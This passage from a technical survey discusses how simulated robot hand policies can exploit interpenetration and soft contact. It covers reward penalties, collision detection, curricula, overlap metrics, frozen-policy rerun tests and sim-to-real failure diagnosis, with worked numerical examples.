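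A more basic difficulty is that depth grows with grip force when contacts are soft. In the earlier example of a 50-gram block, each newton adds 0.4 millimetres, so a 1-millimetre limit rules out any squeeze above 2.5 newtons. A penalty that applies at any depth would favour the weakest grip that holds. Two fingers pinching the block with a friction coefficient of 1 need only about 0.25 newtons each to support its weight, which produces a depth of 0.1 millimetres. That grip would have no margin against a bump, so the policy might drop a real block.

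An allowance would help:

penalty = w · max(0, d − d₀)

where w is the weight of the penalty and d₀ is a depth that costs nothing. If the designer sets d₀ to the distance that the real fingertip compresses under a normal grip, the policy can squeeze that hard without losing reward. In a soft-contact simulator such as MuJoCo, a limit on force would do nearly the same job, since a finger resting 10 millimetres inside the block in this example would be pressing with about 25 newtons. Depth adds more information in PhysX, where a cap on the speed of separation can leave a finger deep inside an object without a correspondingly large force.

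Multiplying the reward by a weight that falls with interpenetration can encourage interpenetration if the total reward is negative. In *IndustReal*, the main insertion reward is −log of the average distance from the goal, which is positive as long as that distance is under one metre. But Dactyl subtracts 20 when the block drops. If an episode totals −20 and interpenetration reduces its weight to 0.24, the total becomes −4.8, so dropping the block with the fingers inside it would score better than dropping it without interpenetration. A hand project could instead subtract a separate penalty for interpenetration, or apply the weight only to positive rewards.

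The policy also needs to observe the overlap it is supposed to avoid, and even detailed information about the object may not be enough. In *DexRepNet++*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained hand policies to grasp, reorient and hand over objects, giving them a description of the object's surface near the hand.

This description includes the distance from each of several points on the hand to the nearest point on the object, and the direction the surface faces there. These distances are never negative, so a hand point 3 millimetres above a flat face and one 3 millimetres below it produce the same distance and direction. The policy would need its other inputs to tell them apart. A signed distance would remove the ambiguity.

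None of the 21 reorientation methods that Abuelsamen examined penalizes interpenetration during training. But NVIDIA's assembly code, which hand projects could use as a working example, reduces the reward as interpenetration depth approaches a millimetre.

### Preventing overlap with better collision detection

The peg experiments ran on a simulator designed to reduce bad contact. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) introduced this simulator, which extends PhysX to handle nuts, bolts and other closely fitting parts. Splitting a nut into convex pieces would distort its thread, so the simulator uses a signed-distance field, a three-dimensional grid that stores the signed distance from each point to the object's surface. The grid typically has at least 256 cells along each side.

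To find contacts, the simulator searches each triangle on one object's surface for the point closest to, or deepest inside, the other object. The field gives the depth at that point, and its slope gives the direction to push the objects apart. A small nut and bolt produce about 16,000 contacts this way. The simulator then groups nearby contacts that face the same direction, keeps the deepest and most widely spread ones, and passes only about 300 to the solver.

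This reduction makes accurate contact practical to simulate. With so few contacts, the Gauss-Seidel solver needs only one substep and 16 iterations for a stable simulation, and more than 1,000 nuts and bolts can run in real time on one GPU. The table shows the computation required for several scenes. Its last column gives the simulated time per second of computing, summed over all copies.

| Scene | Copies | Position iterations | Computing time per physics step | Simulated seconds per second |
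|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole | 1,024 | 4 | 3 ms | 5,689 |
| Nut on a bolt | 1,024 | 20 | 14 ms | 1,219 |
| Set of gears | 1,024 | 4 | 42 ms | 102 |
| Robot arm with nuts and a bolt | 128 | 16 | 4.4 ms | 121 |

For comparison, Abuelsamen cites 150,000 steps per second for Isaac Gym's Shadow Hand task on one GPU. At 60 steps per simulated second, that is 2,500 simulated seconds per real second, about 20 times the rate of the robot-arm scene. The scenes and probably the GPUs differ, so this is only a rough guide to how much detailed contact would slow simulation in a hand project.

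Finding contacts takes most of the time in the first three scenes. In the nut-and-bolt scene, it takes 11 of the 14 milliseconds, and solving for the forces takes the other 3. Doubling the number of solver iterations would therefore add at most about 3 milliseconds, or roughly 20 per cent, so more iterations are practical in a scene like this that already uses detailed collision shapes. They would slow the robot-arm scene proportionally more, because solving for the forces there takes 2.7 of the 4.4 milliseconds.

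Some overlap remains. Narang and colleagues warn that generating one contact per triangle allows penetration on large flat surfaces, and that thin-walled objects such as bottles and boxes still cause problems. The cube, the usual test object for reorientation, ordinarily has two large triangles on each face, so the first warning applies to it unless the designer divides the faces into smaller triangles.

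They also note that reinforcement learning agents commonly exploit inaccuracies in a simulator, and they treat their successful training as qualitative evidence that the simulator is robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because a policy that exploits an error can also succeed. Their comparison of contact forces is more informative. The simulated arm tightened nuts with fingertip forces in the middle of the range that people had produced with a wrench, though no term in its reward depended on force. Because a gripper and a wrench are different tools, the comparison mainly rules out wildly unrealistic forces.

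### Two parts in one hand

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a five-fingered hand with 22 joints. The thumb and index finger hold a bottle cap, syringe plunger or marker cap while the other fingers hold the matching part, and the hand has to fit the two together. The simulation uses signed-distance collision and a physics step of 1/120 of a second. It runs 16 position iterations for the objects and 32 for the hand, which the team says makes contact with several fingers more stable.

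*DeXtreme* used eight position iterations with the same effective step. If each pass leaves 95 per cent of the error, as in the earlier example, 66 per cent remains after eight passes and 19 per cent after 32. The additional iterations could therefore reduce overlap considerably, although how quickly the error shrinks depends on the grasp.

The objects have a contact offset of 5 millimetres and a rest offset of zero, so they aren't configured to overlap. Training ran 256 copies of the scene at once, or 1,024 when the hand's tilt varied. Makoviychuk and colleagues ran many times more copies of their simpler Shadow Hand task.

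On the physical hand, the team ran 20 trials for each object. Alignment required inserting the part more than 1 centimetre, and assembly required ending within 1 centimetre of the target depth.

| Object | Aligned | Assembled | Assembled when replaying simulated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| Syringe | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Marker | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The policies assembled the parts in 48 of 60 trials, so most of those attempts can't have depended on overlap. Replaying the actions from successful simulations worked in only 2 of 60 trials. The simulated physics therefore wasn't accurate enough to predict exactly how the objects would move, but the policies could correct the errors using observations of the objects and the robot's joints.

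For the marker, the policy succeeded in 65 per cent of 500 simulated episodes and 80 per cent of 20 hardware trials. The hardware task wasn't necessarily easier, because the simulated episodes included randomized conditions and 20 trials leave a wide margin of error. Still, if the policy relied on false contact, one would expect its success rate to fall sharply on hardware, and there is no sign of that here.

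Pei and colleagues don't report penetration depth or compare their collision settings with simpler ones, so their results don't show that the 32 iterations or signed-distance collision caused their success. The policy also receives information about both objects, uses earlier observations and trains with noisy measurements, any of which could explain the good transfer.

Overlap also arises before an episode begins. The team takes the hand's starting pose from a picture of a human hand and estimates the objects' poses separately, so the fingers usually start inside the objects. To separate them, the simulator holds the hand still and applies a small random force and twist to each object for two physics steps. It then keeps each object within a set distance of its original pose and sets its speed to zero. This should reduce the overlap, but two steps last only a sixtieth of a second, and the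 distance limit keeps each object near a pose that overlapped the hand. Measuring the penetration depth afterward would show how much overlap remains.

The experiments also exposed an error that more accurate collision shapes don't fix. Flat surfaces pressed together touch over an area, which resists twisting, but the simulator reduced a pinch to two contact points. This made the pinched object unstable, and at some tilt angles the policy never learned to hold it firmly. The policy then failed on the physical hand, even though soft finger pads would have made the pinch more stable there. This error made the simulated task harder than the real one, so a policy could not exploit it.

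### Starting with false physics and removing it

Some projects make the simulation less realistic at first, because an untrained policy drops the object and learns little. *ManipTrans* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated hands to reproduce recorded human motions. It starts with no gravity and very high friction, so that even a clumsy grip holds the object, then restores gravity and lowers the friction to a more realistic value as training continues. It also tightens the limits on how far the object may stray from its recorded path before the episode ends, from 6 centimetres and 90 degrees to 2 centimetres and 30 degrees.

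*DexMachina* leaves gravity alone and attaches invisible springs and dampers to the object. They pull it along its recorded path with a force of roughly

F = k_p · (target position − actual position) − k_v · velocity

and similar terms act on its rotation and on any hinge. At first the object almost moves itself, and the policy earns reward for copying the human's movements and contacts. When the recent averages for the task reward and three other rewards all exceed set thresholds, the training program reduces the strength of the springs. Once k_p falls to 0.01 or below, the program sets both gains to zero.

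A half-kilogram box, for example, weighs about 4.9 newtons. With k_p at 1,000 newtons per metre, the springs alone hold the box about 5 millimetres below its target. With k_p at 100, it sags about 5 centimetres, and the hands have to supply most of the lift to keep it on its path. The policy can therefore practise the whole motion before it has to carry the object.

Such a curriculum discourages the policy from relying on the physics it removes. A grip that needs very high friction earns less reward as friction falls, so the policy has to find another grip. This resembles the comparison that defines an exploit, except that the policy can retrain after each change. But gravity, friction and the springs don't cause interpenetration, so a finger that can sink into the object at the start of training can still do so at the end, unless the curriculum also makes the contacts firmer.

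*DexMachina* describes *ManipTrans* as also relaxing some solver settings. The curriculum tests in *ManipTrans* cover only gravity, friction and error limits, so they don't show the effect of changing solver settings.

One part of the *ManipTrans* reward could work in the opposite direction. When the human fingertips in the recording are close to the object, the policy earns

w · exp(−λ/F)

where F is the total force at those fingertips and w and λ are constants. This reward always rises with force, though by less and less. With λ equal to 1 newton, it is 37 per cent of its maximum at 1 newton, 82 per cent at 5 and 90 per cent at 10. A policy therefore gains a little by squeezing harder even when high friction makes a light touch sufficient, and harder squeezing can increase overlap.

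### Does the *ManipTrans* curriculum help?

In *ManipTrans*, Li and colleagues found that the curriculum helps. When they removed the period of low gravity or high friction, training on complex two-handed motions took longer and reached a lower success rate. Without the looser error limits at the start, training sometimes failed to converge. They tested this only on capping a pen, so the evidence covers a narrow set of motions. Abuelsamen credits only two other hand projects, RotateIt and ViserDex, with testing a curriculum by removing it, but *ManipTrans* did so too.

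*DexMachina* reports that its method significantly outperformed its baselines, including a re-implementation of the *ManipTrans* curriculum. The two papers disagree about which approach is best, but not necessarily about whether lowering gravity and raising friction helps. Li and colleagues compared their curriculum with versions that lacked parts of it, whereas *DexMachina* compared the *ManipTrans* curriculum with a different one.

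The conditions also differed. *ManipTrans* used Isaac Gym, and its main tests excluded oversized objects. *DexMachina* used Genesis and hinged objects, and combined the older curriculum with its own action format and additional rewards. High friction may be less useful when a hand must let go of a box in mid-air and open its lid, because the fingers need to slide and change position. No experiment has tested that explanation, and neither paper measures whether its curriculum affects how deeply the fingers penetrate the object.

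In *IndustReal*, an insertion policy succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time without a curriculum, but only 32.4 per cent with a standard one, which started with the peg partly in the hole and raised it in stages. The team suspects that the policy became too specialized in the early stages. Sampling starting heights from a range that always included the hardest cases raised success to 88.6 per cent.

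A hand project could follow the same principle by including some episodes with normal gravity and friction from the start, and some with the firmest contacts if it also varies contact softness. The peg result makes this worth trying, but it may not carry over because varying starting heights is different from training with unrealistic physics.

### Can the penalty also be the test?

Penetration depth, too, can't serve as an independent check once it has been used in training. *IndustReal* used the same depth program to adjust the reward and to evaluate the finished policies. The program sampled 1,000 points, so it could miss a narrow overlap between them. *IndustReal* also describes running it once per episode during training, which could miss a brief overlap.

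It also measured interpenetration only between the peg and the socket. The gripper's fingers could have sunk into the peg without affecting the score, even though that contact is the one most like a hand holding an object. On the physical robot, when the peg failed to enter the hole at all, it was almost always because it had slipped in the gripper. The team attributes the slipping to weak gripping force and suggests modelling friction more accurately. Unmeasured overlap between the gripper and peg in simulation could have hidden the same problem.

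The objection doesn't make the penalty useless, but it is a reason to use a second measurement. If a policy trains on depth at sampled points, an evaluator can measure depth at different points, at every physics step, and on every pair of bodies that can touch. Rerunning the policy with firmer contacts or in another simulator would be a more independent check, because it doesn't rely on measuring depth. If the policy learned to overlap where the training measurement missed it, at least some of these checks should reveal the overlap.

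Physical trials also avoid the problem, and *IndustReal* did well in them. Its policies fully inserted 100 of 120 parts in one experiment, including 46 of 60 pegs, and 107 of 120 when the robot also had to find and pick up the parts. But these policies were trained with sampled starting heights and a more precise measure of alignment as well as the depth penalty. *IndustReal* reports no hardware trials of policies trained without the penalty, so the physical results don't show how much it contributed.

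## How can one test whether a policy depends on false contact?

Penetration depth and related measurements show how much the hand overlaps the object when a finished policy runs. To find out whether the policy needs that overlap, an evaluator also has to rerun the same policy under contact physics that allow less overlap.

### Measures of overlap

Take many points on the hand's surface, and let dₜ be the depth of the deepest one inside the object at frame t, or zero if none is inside. For a rollout of N frames, the depth measures are

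maximum depth = the largest dₜ

mean depth = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

share beyond δ = (number of frames with dₜ > δ) / N

Intersection volume is the space that the hand and object both occupy. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing space into small cubes, called voxels, and counting those inside both bodies. Simulation displacement, which tests a single pose, is how far the object's centre moves in a fixed time when the simulator holds the hand still and applies gravity. *CPF* (2020), a method for modelling how a hand holds an object, uses maximum penetration depth, intersection volume and simulation displacement, and warns that relying on only one can mislead.

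In one invented ten-second rollout, a rounded fingertip with a radius of 8 millimetres sinks 8 millimetres into a block for 0.2 seconds and otherwise stays on the surface. In another, also ten seconds long and invented, the same fingertip stays 1.5 millimetres deep throughout. When a fingertip of radius R sinks to depth d in a flat face, the volume inside the block is πd²(R − d/3).

| Measure | Brief, deep overlap | Lasting, shallow overlap | Which looks worse |
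|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 8 mm | 1.5 mm | Brief |
| Mean depth | 0.16 mm | 1.5 mm | Lasting |
| Share of frames beyond 2 mm | 2% | 0% | Brief |
| Share of frames beyond 1 mm | 2% | 100% | Lasting |
| Largest volume | 1,072 mm³ | 53 mm³ | Brief |
| Mean volume | 21 mm³ | 53 mm³ | Lasting |

Displacement in simulation could rank the two either way, depending on which frame supplies the pose. If the pose comes from the 0.2 seconds of deep overlap, the block might hang from the finger and hardly move. A pose from any other frame of that rollout would test an ordinary surface grip.

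Scoring a grasp's stability by the object's displacement can also favour overlap. *Hand-Object Contact Consistency Reasoning for Human Grasps Generation* (2021) explains that its simulator's fingertip forces tend to rise with the volume of the fingertips inside the object. A grasp that penetrates the object more deeply can therefore hold it more firmly and score as more stable.

The measures also give conflicting rankings on real recordings. *OAKINK2* (2024), which introduced the OakInk-V2 recordings, compares its grasps with those in two older datasets. The new grasps have the greatest penetration depth (2.5 millimetres, against 1.8 and 1.1) and the greatest displacement, but the smallest intersection volume.

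### One name for several quantities

Papers also define these measures differently. *FlowHOI* (2026), a method for generating hand motions, averages depth over only the points of the hand that are inside the object. This mean can fall even when the overlap grows. If ten points on one finger are 4 millimetres deep, the mean is 4 millimetres. If 30 points on another finger then sink in by 1 millimetre, the mean falls to 1.75 millimetres.

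Thin objects cause a different problem, because the estimated penetration can be small even when a finger passes right through. *GEARS* (2024) defines penetration depth as the shortest movement that would separate the two bodies, but estimates it as the distance from the hand's deepest point inside the object to the object's surface. For a finger stuck through a pen 8 millimetres thick, that estimate can't exceed 4 millimetres, since no point inside the pen is farther than that from its surface. For a card 2 millimetres thick the limit is 1 millimetre, so no finger could exceed a 2-millimetre threshold. *3D Whole-body Grasp Synthesis with Directional Controllability* (2024) instead reports how far the hand would have to back away in one direction to clear the object, which would be much farther for the finger through the card.

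The estimated overlap volume depends on the size of the voxels. *Grasping Field* (2020) uses voxels 5 millimetres wide, or 125 cubic millimetres each. One such voxel has more than twice the volume of the overlap in the lasting example, so the estimate for that example might be zero or far too large.

*Learning Dynamic Grasping* (2026) reports the maximum penetration depth over a whole sequence but averages penetration volume over the frames. In the invented rollouts, the lasting overlap would score better on depth and the brief one would score better on volume. A low score on either measure doesn't guarantee a good grasp, because a hand that never touches the object has no penetration. *FlowHOI* therefore also divides the volume by the contact area.

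### A clean reference doesn't guarantee a clean rollout

Abuelsamen's survey takes its measures from the pen-spinning work described earlier. In *TopoRetarget*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) report the maximum penetration depth and the share of frames in which penetration exceeds 2 millimetres. They calculate both after converting human grasps to a robot hand and before training any policy.

| Conversion method | Maximum depth | Frames beyond 2 mm |
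|---|---|---|
| TopoRetarget | 1.07 mm | 0% |
| OmniRetarget | 1.15 mm | 0% |
| DexPilot | 11.87 mm | 88% |
| Mink | 20.12 mm | 84% |
| GeoRT | 22.22 mm | 96% |

The test used 25 grasps from the ContactPose dataset. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that each grasp supplied one frame. TopoRetarget's optimizer penalizes overlap beyond 1 millimetre, so its maximum overlap of 1.07 millimetres mainly shows that the penalty worked.

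These figures leave out the rollouts. They also don't describe the references the policies learned from, because Wu and colleagues trained the policies on two other sets of motions. During training, the simulator could shift the object by up to 5 millimetres along each axis at the start of an episode and make the hand's collision shapes up to 10 per cent larger. An episode could therefore begin with several millimetres of overlap even if its reference had none. The policy then adds its own corrections to the reference joint angles, and the simulator computes where the fingers end up.

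The depth of overlap in the reference motions doesn't reliably predict success either. On one set of motions, policies trained on OmniRetarget's references succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for each of the three methods with deep overlap. On pen spinning, OmniRetarget did better than those three.

Other projects clean up references too. *C2Dex* (2026) reports a maximum penetration depth of 4 millimetres on one dataset, compared with 23 for the best earlier method. *DexLink* (2026) adjusts the finger joints so that simulations don't start with the hand inside the object. Both remove a source of overlap, but a finger can still sink into the object later, when it presses on it.

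### Why 2 millimetres?

Wu and colleagues give no reason for choosing 2 millimetres, and other limits vary widely. *DexGraspNet* (2022), a large set of simulated grasps, rejects any grasp with penetration deeper than 1 millimetre. *Dexonomy* (2025) allows 10 millimetres and explains that severe penetration may break the simulation and keep the object from moving. *Physics-aware Hand-object Interaction Denoising* (2024), which cleans up noisy hand recordings, accepts up to 15 millimetres.

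People holding real objects would usually fail the 2-millimetre test. In *GRAB* (2020), the modelled hands of people using everyday objects overlapped the objects by an average of 3.25 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The paper attributes the overlap to soft tissue, which flattens against a real object but keeps its shape in the body model. If the depths follow a normal distribution, which fits the percentages the paper reports, about 3 per cent of these grasps are within 2 millimetres.

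In a soft-contact simulator, fingers sink further into lighter objects, so the same squeeze could also fail a fixed limit on penetration depth with a light block and pass it with a heavy one. Such a limit is useful for comparing policies on the same object in the same simulator, but it doesn't separate real grips from false ones.

### Abuelsamen's proposed protocol

In October 2026, Abuelsamen proposed a standard way to report penetration depth. An evaluator runs the policy 100 times in simulation and records the maximum and mean depth of each rollout, along with the share of frames in which depth exceeds 2 millimetres. The measurement uses a dense sample of points on the surface. The code that computes depth must never have been used in the reward or the rule for ending an episode.

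The report should also include the number of sample points, the threshold, the solver's depenetration settings, a confidence interval across rollouts and at least one rendered rollout. The interval treats each rollout as one observation because neighbouring frames are too similar to count separately. With 100 rollouts, a 95 per cent interval for the average extends about 0.2 standard deviations either way, or about 0.4 millimetres if the maximum penetration depth has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres across rollouts.

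According to Abuelsamen, no one has run the protocol. The depth measurement needs only a simulator, but the rest of the protocol would take 942 physical trials to compare two policies on three tasks. Abuelsamen suggests starting with one reorientation task on one hand with 16 actuated joints and releasing every rollout.

The protocol could also include reporting the length of each rollout. A policy that drops the block after two seconds has less time to reach a large maximum than one that keeps turning it for a minute, so the worse policy may appear to have cleaner contact.

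### Rerunning a frozen policy

To test for dependence, the evaluator freezes the policy and runs it in its training simulator, recording success and penetration depth. Each round of runs uses the same starting positions, targets and random disturbances. The evaluator then changes one setting, repeats the runs and restores the original setting before trying the next.

| Change | What it tests | What to keep the same |
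|---|---|---|
| Shorter physics step | Overlap from late detection | Time between the policy's actions |
| More solver iterations | Overlap and false forces from an unfinished solution | Physics step and contact settings |
| Higher or lower depenetration cap | Lodged fingers and sudden pushes | Solver iterations |
| More detailed collision mesh | Contact errors from simplified shapes | Outer size, mass and friction |
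| Different engine | Dependence on one engine's contact model | Masses, friction and motor response, as far as possible |

With Dactyl, for example, the evaluator could replace 10 physics steps of 8 milliseconds with 20 steps of 4 milliseconds, so that the policy still acts every 80 milliseconds. In MuJoCo, shorter steps alone wouldn't reduce the resting depth of a soft contact, so the evaluator would also have to shorten the contact's time constant, preferably as a separate change.

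Raising the depenetration cap should hurt a policy that holds the block with fingers lodged in it, and lowering the cap should hurt a policy that turns the block with sudden pushes. A higher cap could also knock a sound grip loose, which is a reason to look at the individual failures.

Recording depth shows whether the change reduced the overlap at all.

| Depth after the change | Success after the change | What it suggests |
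|---|---|---|
| Lower | About the same | The policy doesn't need the overlap that the change removed |
| Lower | Much lower | The policy may depend on overlap, but another effect of the change could be responsible |
| About the same | Much lower | The policy is sensitive to something else, such as timing, friction or false forces |
| About the same | About the same | The change didn't test dependence on overlap |

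A policy with memory, like Dactyl's, might sense the firmer contact and switch to a different grip. If its success stays the same, it doesn't depend on the overlap, even if it uses overlap when the simulator allows it.

### Innocent reasons for failure

Changing the contact settings also changes when a finger grips and lets go. Suppose a block is turning at 10 radians per second and firmer contact ends a push 10 milliseconds early. The block turns about 6 degrees less before the next finger arrives. A policy that was not trained on this may miss the block, even though its original grip was sound.

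Running the hand without an object can show whether the change affected the motors. If the same commands now move the empty fingers differently, contact with the object can't be the only cause of a failure. Another check is to make a small change that doesn't affect the overlap, such as lowering friction by 10 per cent. If the policy also fails after that change, it is probably fragile in general.

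Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, give examples of failures not caused by false contact. They recorded a real robot handling five objects with grippers, then replayed its commands in MuJoCo, MuJoCo Warp and PhysX. A kettle and a box of gum moved similarly in all three. In PhysX, a pen and a shuttlecock rolled away before the gripper closed, so the loss of a false grip can't have been the cause. Adding resistance to rotation fixed both replays.

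A sponge is harder to judge because it squashes when gripped. The gripper lifted it in MuJoCo but failed in PhysX with its original hard contact. The replay worked after Yang and colleagues set the contact stiffness to 800 newtons per metre, which allows 1.25 millimetres of overlap per newton. The robot had lifted the real sponge, and the overlap represented real compression, even though the outcomes table would suggest dependence on overlap.

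These replays are a stricter test than running a policy, because fixed commands can't correct for an object that moves differently. They also show why the choice of engine matters. MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp use the same contact model, so a policy that works in both may still depend on that model's errors.

### Published experiments that come close

The 2015 engine comparison by Erez, Tassa and Todorov amounts to the physics-step part of this test, with springs in place of a policy. Its simulated hand dropped the capsule when the step was too long, whereas one would expect a grip that needed coarse physics to fail when the step was shortened.

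*GRIP* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the engine test, although it tested fixed grasps. The team used the LEAP Hand, a robot hand with 16 joints, and selected stable grasps from computer-generated candidates using either Isaac Gym or a simulator based on incremental potential contact. Incremental potential contact pushes nearby surfaces apart before they meet and limits each movement so that they never cross. To measure overlap, the team sampled 50,000 points on the hand, compared with 1,000 points per peg in *IndustReal*'s depth check.

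The grasps that Isaac Gym accepted had an average penetration depth of 8.7 millimetres across 800 objects, and 5 millimetres for bottles alone. The other simulator's grasps necessarily had no penetration because it can't start from an overlapping pose, so the team first had to move the fingertips out of the objects and discard any grasps that still overlapped.

Ma and colleagues then trained a grasp generator on each set and tested both in the simulator that forbids overlap. The one trained on grasps from Isaac Gym succeeded 7.9 per cent of the time, and the other 26.3 per cent. Grasps that pass in Isaac Gym are evidently poor training data for a simulator that forbids overlap. But Ma and colleagues don't report how often each generator's grasps succeeded in Isaac Gym, so the result doesn't show how much of the success there came from overlap. They had also used the test simulator to select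 the better generator's training data.

*Intersection-free Robot Manipulation with Soft-Rigid Coupled Incremental Potential Contact* (2023) repaired a set of DexGraspNet grasps that overlapped their objects by an average of 37 millimetres. Success rose only from 0 to 2.8 per cent because, according to the paper, most of the poses weren't valid grasps in the first place. A test of dependence on false contact needs a policy that succeeds often before the false contact is removed, so that a drop in success can be measured.

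### An invented example

In an invented example, two policies each turn a block successfully in 80 of 100 episodes. An evaluator reruns both from the same starting positions, once with slightly lower friction and once with firmer contacts.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the training simulator | 80 | 80 |
| Average maximum depth | 5 mm | 3 mm |
| Successes with 10% less friction | 77 | 76 |
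| Successes with firmer contacts | 78 | 45 |
| Average maximum depth with firmer contacts | 1 mm | 1 mm |

Policy A's fingers sink in deeper, but policy B depends more on the contacts that allow this overlap, so it would be wrong to choose B because it has less overlap.

Both sets of runs use the same starting positions, so the evaluator can compare them episode by episode. Suppose that with firmer contacts, policy A fails in 7 episodes where it had succeeded and succeeds in 5 where it had failed. For policy B, the numbers are 38 and 3. A's success rate then falls by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a gain of 5 to a loss of 9. B's falls by an estimated 35 points, with an interval from 24 to 46.

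The friction result makes general fragility a poor explanation for B's loss, but firmer contacts could still have upset its timing. The evaluator would next look at the 38 episodes that B lost. If B dropped the block at the moments when a finger had been deep inside it in the original runs, the case for a contact exploit would be much stronger. If B usually dropped the block while its fingers were changing position, when the original runs showed little overlap, timing would be the more likely cause.

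## When a hand policy fails on hardware, is simulated contact to blame?

Researchers usually discover a problem when a policy that works in simulation drops the object on a real hand. False contact could be the cause, but so could wrong friction, badly modelled motors, delays, errors in locating the object or worn hardware. None of the hardware experiments below isolates the effect of false contact. There is better evidence that motor modelling matters, because two teams varied how closely the simulated robot matched the real one and found that success on the real robot changed.

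### Telling the causes apart

Moving a policy from a simulator to a robot changes many things at once, so a failure on hardware isn't enough to identify the cause. Each possible explanation has to be tested separately.

| Possible cause | What one might see on the robot | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| False contact | Drops at moments when, in simulation, a finger was deep inside the object | The frozen policy also fails in simulation with firmer contacts |
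| Wrong friction | The object slips at a contact that holds in simulation | The frozen policy fails in simulation once friction matches the real surfaces |
| Motor behaviour | Joints miss their commanded angles even when the hand is empty | A policy trained with a better motor model succeeds |
| Delay | Fingers make the right movements too late | Adding the measured delay to the simulator reproduces the failure |
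| Pose estimation | Fingers reach for a place where the object isn't | A more accurate tracking system restores success |
| Worn hardware | A policy does worse than it once did on the same hand | A repair restores success |

A team can test most of these causes by adding the robot's error to the simulator or removing it from the robot. It can test for false contact only in simulation, because real fingers can't enter an object.

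Different faults can also produce the same symptom. If a fingertip moves at 0.15 metres per second and its command arrives 50 milliseconds late, it is 7.5 millimetres behind where it should be. A camera error could misplace it by the same distance. Either way, the finger may press too weakly and let the object slip, which looks like a friction error.

Zhao and colleagues list four gaps between their simulator and their robot: perception, motors, contact physics, and situations absent from training. Any of the first three can lead to the fourth. For example, a finger that moves late may tip the object to an unfamiliar angle, and the policy may drop it several seconds later while trying to recover. The original error can therefore be hard to spot in a video of the drop.

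Any of these causes could explain Dactyl's drop from a median of 50 targets in simulation to 13 on the hand, and the differences between *DeXtreme*'s training seeds.

### How much do the motors matter?

A manufacturer's model of a hand can be wrong even when the hand touches nothing. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), a project on two-handed manipulation, moved the joints of a real hand one at a time and replayed the same movements in simulation. With the manufacturer's model, the simulated joints were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. In a joint 95 millimetres from the fingertip, that error moves the fingertip by 1.3 to 5.1 millimetres, which is comparable to many of the overlaps discussed earlier. Fitting the motor parameters reduced the difference to about the size of the real hand's own tracking error, 0.11 to 0.22 degrees.

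*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports a similar problem with the LEAP Hand, where the simulator's standard motor model didn't reproduce the real hand's motion. The real motors had almost no damping and enforced a speed limit, so the team added that limit to the simulator. Both teams found these errors by comparing joint movements, without having to model contact with an object.

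In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect grasping by a humanoid robot with two multi-fingered hands. Their tuning program creates many simulated robots with randomly chosen parameters, such as joint limits and the inertia of each part. It sends the same joint commands to all of them and to the real robot, then picks the simulated robot whose movements best match the real robot's. The search takes less than four minutes.

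Grasping succeeded on the real robot in 8 of 10 tests with the best-fitting model and in none of 10 with the worst-fitting model. Since the program scores only how well the joints follow their commands, this is good evidence that errors in the robot model can cause transfer to fail without false contact. But the search can also change general physics settings, so the two models may have differed in more than their motors and joints.

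*FunGrasp* (2024) offers further support. It tested grasping on real robots with and without fitting the simulated joints to the real ones, using five reference grasps per object. The version without the fitting did worst on nearly all the objects.

### What can ten trials support?

In Abuelsamen's survey, 39 papers state how many hardware trials they ran per condition. The most common number is ten, used in 16 of those papers. Another 19 papers tested on a real robot without giving any number of trials.

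Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval for a success rate. For a measured rate p over n trials, its limits are

(2np + z² ± z·√(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For the 8 successes in 10 tests with the best-fitting model, this becomes

(19.84 ± 6.27) / 27.68

or 49 to 94 per cent. The true rate could be that of a policy that fails half the time or of one that seldom fails.

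Ten trials can still reveal a very large difference. If both models led to the same true success rate, a split as uneven as 8 successes to 0 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. A split of 8 to 6 would be almost no evidence of a difference. Abuelsamen notes that even with 20 trials per method, a gap of 20 percentage points isn't statistically distinguishable from chance.

The interval also covers only the luck of the trials, not the variation between training runs.

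### What went wrong with pen spinning?

The claim about a "pure physics" gap mentioned earlier comes from PenSpin, a project in which Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained an Allegro Hand to keep a pen-like object turning between its fingers (*Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"*, 2024). They first trained a policy in Isaac Gym that could observe properties that are hard to measure on a real robot, such as the object's exact pose, mass and friction. They then trained other policies to imitate it using only information available on the robot.

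A policy that used vision and touch did reasonably well in simulation but badly on the real hand. The team counted a half turn as a success, and the policy never managed one with eight of the ten test objects. Typically the thumb and index finger turned the object 90 degrees and then dropped it. Wang and colleagues explain that the real object wobbled so much that the camera images no longer resembled the training images. The change in the images accounts for the policy's errors, but something physical must have caused the wobble.

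A policy that observed only joint angles dropped the object within a few steps even in simulation, so it was never transferred to hardware.

The team then replayed the first policy's commands on the real hand without feedback. They chose 15 long simulated runs, tried them on three objects, and kept the recording whenever an object made a full turn, until they had 15 recordings per object. They also trained a new joint-angle policy to copy the first policy's recorded runs in simulation, then fine-tuned it on the 45 real recordings.

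The table averages the published success rates over the ten objects.

| Controller | Average success on the hand |
|---|---|
| Vision and touch, transferred directly | 3% |
| Joint angles, trained on simulated runs only | 24% |
| Joint angles, trained on real recordings only | 32% |
| Replayed commands | 47% |
| Joint angles, trained on simulated runs and then real recordings | 65% |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials behind these rates. In a separate test of 50 trials (five attempts from each of 10 random starting grasps), the fine-tuned policy succeeded 78, 82 and 74 per cent of the time on three objects, compared with 54, 46 and 34 per cent for replayed commands.

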